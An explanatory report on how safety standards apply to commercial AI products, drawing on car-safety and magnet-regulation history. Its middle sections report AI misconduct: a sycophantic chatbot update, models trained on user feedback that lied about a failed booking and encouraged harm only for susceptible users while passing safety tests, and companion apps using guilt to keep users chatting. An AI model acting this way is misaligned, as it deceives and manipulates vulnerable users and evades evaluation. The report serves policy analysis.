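# Safety standards and the harms of commercial AI products after release

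## What a mandatory safety standard is

A mandatory safety standard is a legal requirement that a product must meet before a company may sell it or keep it in use. Governments set such standards for cars, toys, electrical goods and medical devices, and enforce them by checking products that people already own, ordering companies to repair or withdraw faulty ones, and issuing fines. This system applies unevenly to commercial AI products such as chatbots, robotaxis and talking toys, and barely covers some of the most widely used ones.

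A new passenger car in the United States must be able to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets that limit and the test conditions: a road surface with a specified grip, a pedal force of no more than 500 newtons, and no wheel locked for longer than a tenth of a second while the car is moving faster than 15 km/h. The limit rises to 85 metres if the antilock system has failed and to 168 metres if one brake circuit has failed. *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* limits the forces and accelerations measured on dummies in test crashes.

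ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, had more than one billion weekly users by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). No US law had required it to pass a safety test. A month earlier, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had drafted the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill that state legislatures can choose to adopt. It would require independent testing, before release, of any chatbot that minors can be expected to use.

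### Hazard, risk and defect

Most writers of safety standards use the terms defined in *Safety aspects* (2014), published by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as boiling water in a kettle. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so the risk from the kettle depends on how many people handle it, how easily it tips, and how badly the water burns.

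The same terms apply to a chatbot. Its capacity to give a wrong drug dose in a confident tone is a hazard. The risk depends on how many people ask about doses, how many act on the answer, and what the error does to them. Total harm grows with the number of users, so a failure that injures one user in a million each week would injure a thousand people a week if the chatbot had a billion users.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A safe product in this sense still has hazards. Every safety standard therefore contains a judgement about how much risk to accept, and the guide advises drafters to revisit that judgement when better technology becomes affordable.

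The guide also requires drafters to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour, including the behaviour of children. A teenager confiding in a homework assistant is an example. The guide ranks design changes as the best way to reduce risk, followed by guards and protective devices, with information for the user last, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. A notice under the text box that the chatbot can make mistakes belongs to the weakest group.

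A defect is a fault in a product's design, manufacture or instructions that makes it unreasonably dangerous. It differs from noncompliance, which is failure to meet a particular standard. A product can have a defect even if it complies with every standard, or if no standard exists for it. The *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, says that if the agency or the maker finds a safety-related defect in a car part or accessory that no federal standard covers, the maker must notify the owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge. A duty to fix defects can therefore apply to a new kind of product years before anyone has written a standard for it, provided that some authority has power over the product.

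### Mandatory and voluntary standards

A regulation is a binding rule that a public authority makes under powers granted by a legislature. The word "standard" can refer to binding or voluntary requirements. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* uses it only for voluntary documents and calls compulsory ones "technical regulations". In American law, however, the brake and crash regulations for vehicles are officially called Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The adjectives "mandatory" and "voluntary" make clear which kind is meant.

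A voluntary standard is a technical specification that industry and other parties agree on, usually through a standards organisation. A4 paper follows one, and making paper in other sizes is legal, though few printers will take it. A voluntary standard becomes binding when a contract or a law requires it, and the notes to the U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards* record two instances. The testing company Underwriters Laboratories had a standard to stop automatic garage doors from trapping people. In 1990 Congress required every residential opener manufactured from January 1991 to meet it. In 2008 Congress also made a specification for child-resistant caps on petrol cans mandatory, and added that later versions would become law automatically unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objected within 60 days.

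Voluntary standards can also prevent mandatory ones. Under the same statute, the Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to follow it. This saves public effort when an industry cooperates, but it also makes the Commission's power to act depend partly on a prediction of whether companies will comply.

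The European Union's harmonised standards fall between voluntary and mandatory. European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies are free to ignore them, but if a company follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard.

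### Design, performance and process standards

Standards also differ in what they require. A design standard prescribes how to build the product, such as the US brake rule's requirement that the driver work the main brakes with a foot control. A performance standard, such as the 70-metre limit, sets a result to reach in a defined test and leaves the design to the maker. A process standard prescribes how an organisation must manage risk, without setting the result. Restaurant hygiene rules often take this form. They require the kitchen to identify where food could become contaminated, check those points, and keep a record.

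Trade law and safety law both favour performance requirements over design requirements. Under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, standards bodies should specify performance rather than design wherever appropriate. In 1981 Congress removed the Consumer Product Safety Commission's power to regulate design and construction, so the commission's own standards may now contain only performance requirements and requirements for warnings or instructions. The reason is that a design requirement can exclude a product that performs well. A robotaxi built without pedals, for example, cannot satisfy the foot-control clause however short its stopping distance, so its maker needs an exemption or a rule change. The crash standard already has clauses for vehicles without manual driving controls.

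Drafters can write a performance standard only if someone knows in advance which result to require. Otherwise, they specify a process instead. ISO/IEC describe the choice by who assesses the risk. The drafting committee can assess specific, known hazards, or the standard can leave each manufacturer to identify and assess hazards itself. The second approach suits a technology whose failures are still being discovered, but a company can follow every step and still release a harmful product. AI standards have begun with this approach. The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, published in October 2026, covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems.

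### From rule to remedy

Safety regulation runs in a cycle. A legislature or agency writes a rule. The maker or an outside body checks the product against the rule, which is called conformity assessment. The maker sells the product, and someone then has to watch how it behaves in use, which European law calls post-market monitoring. Users, doctors, police and the maker report harm, and the law often requires the maker to report the worst events, or "serious incidents". If the reports point to a fault, the maker offers a remedy or an authority orders one, usually a recall. For software, a recall may be an update that the owner hardly notices. A fine or a lawsuit may follow, and the authority may revise the rule.

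Harm often comes before the first rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026), Congress set up federal vehicle safety regulation in 1966, after road deaths had risen through the 1950s and 1960s. The first standards followed in February 1967. The same briefing lists a crash investigation among the events that can lead NHTSA to start work on a new standard today.

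Some products need an authority's approval before sale, as the riskiest medical devices do in the US. Others need certification by an independent body, which European law requires for certain machines and medical devices. In other cases the maker certifies its own product, as car manufacturers do in the US. NHTSA does not approve models before sale. The manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets every applicable standard, and must take "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA has confirmed that the test procedures in the standards govern the agency's own tests, which it has run since 1968. The requirement that a car "pass" the brake test means that it must be capable of passing if the government tests it.

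Self-certification works tolerably under these conditions because anyone can check the claim. The Vehicle Safety Act requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety, and use objective terms. A stopping distance clearly meets the last requirement, but an inspector would have far less to measure in a maker's assurance that its chatbot is "appropriate for teenagers."

Control after sale covers inspection, incident reports, recalls, fines and lawsuits. It matters more for AI products than for most goods because a company can change a chatbot at any time after release. A test done in March is therefore weak evidence about the version people use in June.

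### The authorities

No single body in the United States or Europe oversees all AI products. Each authority oversees those that fall under its existing powers or that a new law assigns to it.

| Authority | What it does | AI products that it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), US | Sets vehicle safety standards, tests vehicles, oversees recalls | Robotaxis and driver-assistance software |
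| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), US | Sets standards for household and children's goods and oversees recalls | AI toys and home robots; its power over a chatbot with no physical product is doubtful |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), US | Reviews many medical devices before sale and monitors them afterwards | Software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment; general chatbots mostly fall outside |
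| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), US | Acts against unfair or deceptive business practices | Almost any commercial AI product, chatbots included, but only after release |
| State attorneys general, US | Enforce state consumer protection laws, and many of the newer state AI laws, in court | Any AI product on offer to the state's residents |
| European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | The models behind the large chatbots |
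| National market surveillance authorities, EU | Inspect products on their national markets and can order their withdrawal | AI systems under the AI Act, and AI toys and appliances under other product law |

In the United States, the FTC and the state attorneys general are therefore mainly responsible for overseeing general chatbots, and neither approves products before sale. The FTC can demand information, and in 2025 it asked large technology companies how they protect minors from emotional manipulation by companion chatbots, which are AI systems that maintain an ongoing personal relationship with the user. The law firm Faegre Drinker's bulletin *California Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and More Developments* (2025) reports that inquiry and a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as "products" and let federal and state attorneys general, and individuals, sue over harm the systems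 cause. American product law has not settled whether software counts as a product.

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. Since 2025, legislators in Washington, D.C., and all but one of the 50 states have proposed 464 bills on chatbot safeguards or the use of AI in health care, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (2026), and more than half of those states have enacted at least one. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires the chatbot to disclose that it is not human and to remind minors every three hours to take a break, according to *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026). Both are binding design requirements that an inspector could easily verify, but meeting them does not establish whether the chatbot's conversations cause harm.

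### The EU AI Act as a product safety law

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, applies the methods of European product safety law to software, with requirements that rise with the risk, conformity assessment before sale, and monitoring afterwards. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026. The Act's main safety requirements apply to the second level, high-risk systems. These include safety components of products, such as the AI in robot-assisted surgery, and listed uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring credit. The listed uses show that the Act protects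 fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and so covers more than "harm" in the ISO/IEC sense. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 but have been postponed. A Future of Privacy Forum timeline, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, gives the new dates as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, attributes the delay partly to late standards. Limited-risk systems, the third level, have transparency duties, and the Act sets no rules for the fourth level, which is everything else. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, with duties that depend on their capabilities. An ordinary chatbot normally belongs to the limited-risk level, and since August 2026 its provider has had to make clear to users that they are dealing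 with a machine, as the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* explains.

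## How commercial optimisation produces harms that appear after release

A chatbot that tells its users it is a machine, as the AI Act requires, can still harm them. Some of that harm comes from how companies improve their products. A company would like to know how much value users get, but value is hard to measure, so it uses a proxy, which is something it can count that usually rises with value, such as sales, minutes of use, the share of users who return the next day, or clicks on a thumbs-up button. The company makes several variants of the product, shows each one to a random group of users (an A/B test), keeps the variant that scores highest on the proxy, and repeats the process from there.

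This routine can cause harm that nobody intends. If flattery brings users back more often but leaves a few of them worse off, and the company measures only how often users return, each round of testing favours a more flattering product. The harm grows only if it is linked to that measure. Testing does not favour a harmful feature that has no effect on how often users return, and it removes one that drives them away.

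Let x be a design, R(x) the revenue it brings in, and H(x) the harm it does, expressed in money. The company chooses x to maximise

R(x) − λH(x)

where λ is the fraction of the harm that law and reputation make the company pay for. If a new variant adds $2 million in revenue and $10 million in harm, the company gains from adopting it whenever λ is below 0.2. If nobody has noticed the harm, λ is in effect zero.

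Some of H(x) falls on third parties, such as a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi or a voter misled by a generated post. The customer loses nothing, so has no selfish reason to switch to a safer product. The rest falls on users who misjudge their own interest, and their mistakes directly affect the proxy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why users reward bad answers. People like having their views confirmed, they rate an answer before they see its consequences, and they cannot see everything the system did. Better information may help these users, but it does little for third parties, who depend on liability or a binding rule for protection.

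### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, especially through flattery and agreement.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward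 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update generally scored well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

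OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore in use for about five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

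*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the variant known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before release to discuss its sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

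The withdrawal also fixed less than it seemed to. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because reverting to an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

Several states have since sued. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports a June 2026 complaint alleging that the company put speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety. The state has not proved this in court.

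### Experiments on approval, sales and attention

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode cannot show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Williams and colleagues tested the effect of user feedback alone in a simulation. They had other language models play users and rate answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to behave safely. They then retrained it on the ratings over several rounds. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. They gave low ratings to answers that admitted the failure, and the retrained model told them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use and gave high ratings to encouragement, and the retrained model encouraged them.

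The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward such answers, so these results do not show how often real people would. The researchers partly addressed this limitation in a further experiment, where only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations were susceptible. The model still came to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in the users' background descriptions. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored no worse than the original.

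The remedies worked poorly too. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies in the booking task, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Competition for customers can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated audience members chose between pairs of messages, and training reinforced the winners. Another language model then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for a version of the training in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

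| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Content checked | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
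| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The paper's abstract gives more dramatic figures, partly because it reports relative increases. For elections, it also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The table shows a less uniform pattern. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, but disinformation in Llama's posts fell while the posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, so competition cannot be the whole explanation. The persuasive gains carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked, Llama's sales pitches, where participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

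Neither experiment involved products on the market. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by sending each 200 goodbyes at the end of short conversations, with GPT-4o writing most of the user's side. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It sold no premium features and was run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Flourish's result fits the commercial explanation, but a single app is weak evidence, and the audit could not show whether the other companies had designed the replies, selected them through testing, or failed to remove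 them.

The same researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. On average, people who received the neutral farewell sent 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds, compared with 3.60 messages and 98 seconds when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say.

A minute and a half is little time for a user to lose, but enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement in this experiment. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed longer and wrote more after the hint. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five manipulative farewells, but not the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell. In about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave, yet a company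 that judged the product by message volume would have recorded all the extra messages as success.

Evidence on longer-term harm is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of AI companions over time and found that heavy early users tended to remain heavy users, and that this sustained use was associated with lower well-being later. The indirect associations between early use and later well-being were small (−0.02 to −0.03) and only just statistically significant, and there was no significant direct association. An earlier month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, followed 981 people and found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most. In both studies, unhappiness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

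### Why tests before release miss such harm

Consider a product that seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. If the maker first tries it on 3,000 people for a year, the probability that none of them comes to harm is

(1 − 1/100,000)^3,000 ≈ 97%

If a billion people then use the product, about 10,000 of them will suffer serious harm every year.

A trial in which no one is harmed still puts an upper limit on the risk. If the true risk is p, all n participants escape harm with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 people are followed for a year without a case, the bound is one in 1,000, which would allow a million cases a year among a billion users. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the maker would need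 to follow 300,000 people for a year without a case.

Psychosis and suicide also occur among people who don't use the product, so a trial must compare users with non-users. If one person in 1,000 has a breakdown each year, and the product adds one case per 100,000 people, each group would need roughly 160 million people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than any trial before release could enrol.

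Commercial gains are much easier to detect than rare harms. If half of users normally return the next day, a two-week A/B test with a million users in each group can reliably detect a change of 0.2 percentage points in that return rate. Over the same two weeks, a harm that affects one user in 100,000 a year would occur an average of 0.4 times per group, so the company would probably not see it.

Averages also hide harm that falls on a small group. When eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company replied that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Even with that average, a small number of teenagers could be spending many hours a day on it.

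Testers are more likely to detect a rare harm if they know who is at risk. If the one-in-100,000 harm falls entirely on 2% of users, the risk within that group is one in 2,000. A year-long trial of 3,000 people from the group would have about a 78% chance of showing at least one case, compared with 3% for a random sample of the same size. But it is hard to identify these people in advance and to justify exposing them to the risk.

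A user can click the thumbs-up button seconds after reading an answer, but harms such as dependence may take months to develop. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that ChatGPT's safeguards could degrade in long conversations. A test made up of single questions would not reveal this degradation.

Updates can also make a trial's results obsolete before the trial ends. By the April episode, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year.

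None of this excuses the release of the April update. Sycophancy was common enough for staff to notice it before release and for users to complain at once, but no release test measured it. OpenAI was also not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. When it later analysed a sample, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. The figure does not show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, since some would have been ill anyway. But a random sample of 3,000 users would contain about two such people, so OpenAI would have had a good chance of finding some if it had looked.

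### When the market rewards safety

Companies have commercial reasons to avoid harm even where no law requires it. OpenAI withdrew the April update after users complained, faster than a regulator could have acted. A subscriber who stays for years is worth more than one who is hooked for a month and then leaves, and a subscriber who chats all day on a flat fee adds to computing costs without paying more. Business customers also have reason to care about safety, because they may have to answer to their clients or to a court for what the chatbot does. They can test it before buying and write safety terms into the contract.

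These incentives work when the buyer can notice the harm, trace it to the product and switch to another one. They are strong when a company's customer service chatbot insults its clients, but weak when a user slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot. They fail when the harm falls on someone who is not a customer.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the reputational penalty by showing 1,137 adults a chatbot's reply to a goodbye and asking how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 for a neutral reply and 74 for one in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm in a role-play. It was 43 when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, which is not significantly different from the neutral reply. Reputation would therefore discourage the arm grab, the crudest tactic, but not the hint, which had kept people longest. Subscriptions do not remove the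 incentive either, since the companion apps that used these tactics earned much of their money from subscriptions.

Customers sometimes dislike the safer product. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff in a message that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

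Lawsuits can raise λ. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every US state over harm to children, and promised stronger safety measures. These measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, as Levy reports. OpenAI responded to the eight states' suits by calling for industry-wide policies. Both companies have an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is sound. A company that gives up engagement on its own risks losing users to its rivals, and a rule that binds all of them reduces that risk.

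## How well mandatory standards have worked for older products

Cars provide the longest record of whether mandatory standards reduce harm. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) estimated for NHTSA that seat belts, air bags, stronger door locks and other technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. The estimated number of lives saved per year rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012.

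### Counting deaths that did not happen

Nobody can identify the people whom an air bag saved, so Kahane started from the people who died. NHTSA has kept a record of every fatal crash since 1975. It has also compared cars built just before and just after a model received a new device, to estimate by what fraction the device reduces deaths in a given type of crash. If several devices reduce the risk by fractions e₁, e₂ and so on, each measured in cars that already had the earlier devices, then

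deaths without the devices = actual deaths ÷ [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…]

In a frontal crash with another vehicle, an energy-absorbing steering column reduces a driver's risk of death by an estimated 12.1%, a lap and shoulder belt by 42%, and an air bag by 25.3%. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in cars with all three devices. Without the devices, about 1,000 would have died (381 ÷ (0.879 × 0.58 × 0.747)), so the devices saved about 619 lives. Kahane repeated this calculation for every recorded death, allowing for the person's seat, belt use and type of crash.

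This approach separates the effect of vehicle technology from the effects of other changes. Occupant deaths per mile travelled fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, but roads, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws also improved, and the share of young drivers shrank. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology reduced the risk by 56% and everything else reduced it by 57%. Together, these reductions leave 0.44 × 0.43, or 19%, of the original risk.

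The total is hypothetical. Kahane assumes that people would have driven the same way in more dangerous cars, and concedes that voters might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits if deaths had kept climbing. The model also leaves out any device without a statistically significant effect on deaths, which may inflate the total. In addition, NHTSA was assessing its own work.

Other methods give very different answers. FairWarning reports an estimate by the injury epidemiologist Leon Robertson that vehicle standards and traffic laws together prevented 5.8 million deaths from 1968 to 2015. That estimate implies hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year without them. Americans are unlikely to have kept driving as before if that many people were dying, so Kahane's figure, which adds up separate estimates for each safety device, is more reliable.

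### How much credit the standards deserve

Kahane attributes 547,938 of the lives saved, or 89%, to technologies that met a standard already in force, and the other 65,563 to voluntary improvements. This split gives the standards generous credit, because it counts every energy-absorbing steering column in cars built after the rule took effect in January 1968, even though at least half of new cars already had them in the 1967 model year.

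Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) used a stricter test in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, based on the last model year before NHTSA proposed each rule. If 30% of new cars already had the technology that year, they treated 30% as voluntary in every later year and credited the standard with the rest. They estimated that vehicle technologies saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019 and attributed 552,174 of them, or 64%, to the standards.

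Even 64% may be too high, because the voluntary share would probably have kept growing without a rule. Car makers had other reasons to improve, such as the crash tests that IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, has run since 1995 to encourage designs that go beyond the federal standards. But some early voluntary equipment may have fallen short of the later standard, in which case the standard deserves more credit. The true number is uncertain, but the estimate would have to be far too high for the standards to look like a failure. Simons and colleagues put the cost of the equipment and extra fuel attributable to the standards at $586 billion in 2019 dollars. The savings in medical care, lost work, property damage and similar costs came to $2.27 trillion, without placing any value on life itself.

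Seat belts account for more than half of Kahane's total, but they also show that a product standard can be limited by whether people use what it requires. New cars had to have belts from 1968, yet as late as 1983 fewer than 15% of people wore them. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, after states began to require people to wear belts. The steering column, by contrast, saved about 80,000 lives and didn't depend on people taking any action.

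### The magnet rule that a court removed

Car safety standards have stayed in force, so the effects of removing a standard can only be observed in other products, such as small magnets. From 2009, shops sold large numbers of desk toys made of hundreds of magnetic balls, typically 5 mm across. A child who swallows two or more can be severely injured, because the magnets attract each other through the walls of the bowel, cut off its blood supply and can perforate it.

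In 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) halted sales of the magnet sets and ordered a recall, according to HealthDay. It proposed a mandatory standard the same year and published the final version in October 2014, which took effect in April 2015. A federal appeals court struck down the standard in November 2016, and the sets came back on sale. The table gives hospital figures from CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022), the replacement rule. The national estimates come from a sample of emergency departments and leave out products the new rule does not cover, such as kitchen magnets.

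| Year | Estimated emergency cases | Cases in the sample | Status of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,900 | 91 | None |
| 2011 | 2,500 | 101 | None |
| 2012 | 2,700 | 115 | Proposed in September |
| 2013 | 2,000 | 88 | Proposed |
| 2014 | Too few for an estimate | 62 | Final text published in October |
| 2015 | 1,200 | 61 | In force from April |
| 2016 | 1,400 | 77 | In force until November |
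| 2017 | 2,900 | 112 | None |
| 2018 | 2,400 | 120 | None |
| 2019 | 1,800 | 91 | None |
| 2020 | 2,200 | 96 | None |
| 2021 | 2,500 | 105 | None |

Cases averaged about 2,300 a year in 2010–2013, 1,300 in 2014–2016 and 2,400 in 2017–2021. A steady trend in parenting or medicine could explain a change in one direction, but probably not a fall followed by a rise when the rule ended.

Calls to poison centres followed a similar course. Leah Middelberg and colleagues counted 5,738 magnet exposures among children and teenagers, according to Physician's Weekly. The average fell from 418 a year in 2008–2011 to 281 in 2012–2017. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Calls to Poison Centers about High-Powered Magnets Increased by 444%* (2021) reported the later rise, but the study's own counts suggest a smaller one. Subtracting the earlier cases from the total leaves about 2,380 for the 22 months from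 January 2018 to October 2019, or 1,300 a year. That is an increase of about 360% over the 2012–2017 average, still far steeper than the rise in the hospital figures. Worried parents may call about a magnet that does no harm, and only 3.9% of all the exposures had a confirmed medical effect.

A harder problem is that the sample contained only 62 cases in 2014, before the standard took effect. CPSC argues that companies had begun to comply in advance, but the halt to sales in 2012 explains the low number at least as well. *Magnet Ingestions in Children Presenting to Emergency Departments in the United States*, a separate study of hospital data, also dates the removal of the magnets from the market to 2012.

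Shihan Qu, the founder of Zen Magnets, which won the court case, gave TODAY another explanation. Qu said that strong magnets in children's toys had been illegal since 2009, and that CPSC visibly stopped enforcing that ban once the rule on adult sets was gone. Qu has an obvious interest in this explanation, and the hospital data give it little support. Staff could identify the type of product in 310 of the sampled cases, and only 13 of those involved toys that the children's standard covered.

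In most cases, the notes did not identify the product. CPSC concluded that many of these magnets came from the sets, partly because cases fell while the rule was in place, so it cannot use the same fall as independent proof that the rule worked. There is strong evidence that fewer children were hurt when the sets were hard to buy, but weaker evidence that the 2014 standard, rather than the earlier halt to sales, caused the first decline. The standard's removal mattered most, because it allowed sellers to return to the market legally.

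CPSC's new rule took effect in October 2022 and covers magnetic jewellery as well as desk toys. Any loose magnet small enough to swallow must have a "flux index" below 50. The index is the square of the magnet's maximum surface field, in kilogauss, multiplied by its cross-section in square millimetres. A typical 5 mm ball has an index between 300 and 400.

### When people respond by taking more risk

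Economists have long objected that people respond to safety measures by taking more risks, which offsets some of the benefit. For example, a driver who feels well protected may go faster. This is called offsetting behaviour. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman used the pattern of road deaths from 1947 to 1965 to predict deaths in the years after the first federal standards. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman found that total deaths were no lower than predicted, and concluded that drivers had cancelled the benefit by taking more risks. Some of the data suggested that fewer occupants died but more pedestrians did.

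Peltzman's data ended in 1972, when most cars on the road had been built before the standards or soon after them. Kahane later estimated that safety technology prevented just 5% of potential occupant deaths that year. An effect that small is hard to detect using a forecast of national road deaths, so Peltzman's result is weak evidence that the offset was complete.

Later researchers tested more directly whether drivers offset safety gains by taking more risks. If seat belts make drivers reckless, more people outside the car should be hurt. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared US states as they adopted belt laws and found no significant evidence of this, though they also found that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) got results closer to Peltzman's. In their data on individual drivers, air bags and antilock brakes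 had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they attributed this to faster driving.

Riskier driving probably cancels more of the benefit of equipment that changes how the car feels to drive. Antilock brakes, which let a driver brake hard and still steer, are one example, and they are not on Kahane's list of devices with a significant effect on deaths. A steering column that collapses in a crash does not change how the car feels to drive. Kahane's total would be too high if safer cars had led to riskier driving, but the research since 1975 makes it unlikely that this cancelled the whole benefit.

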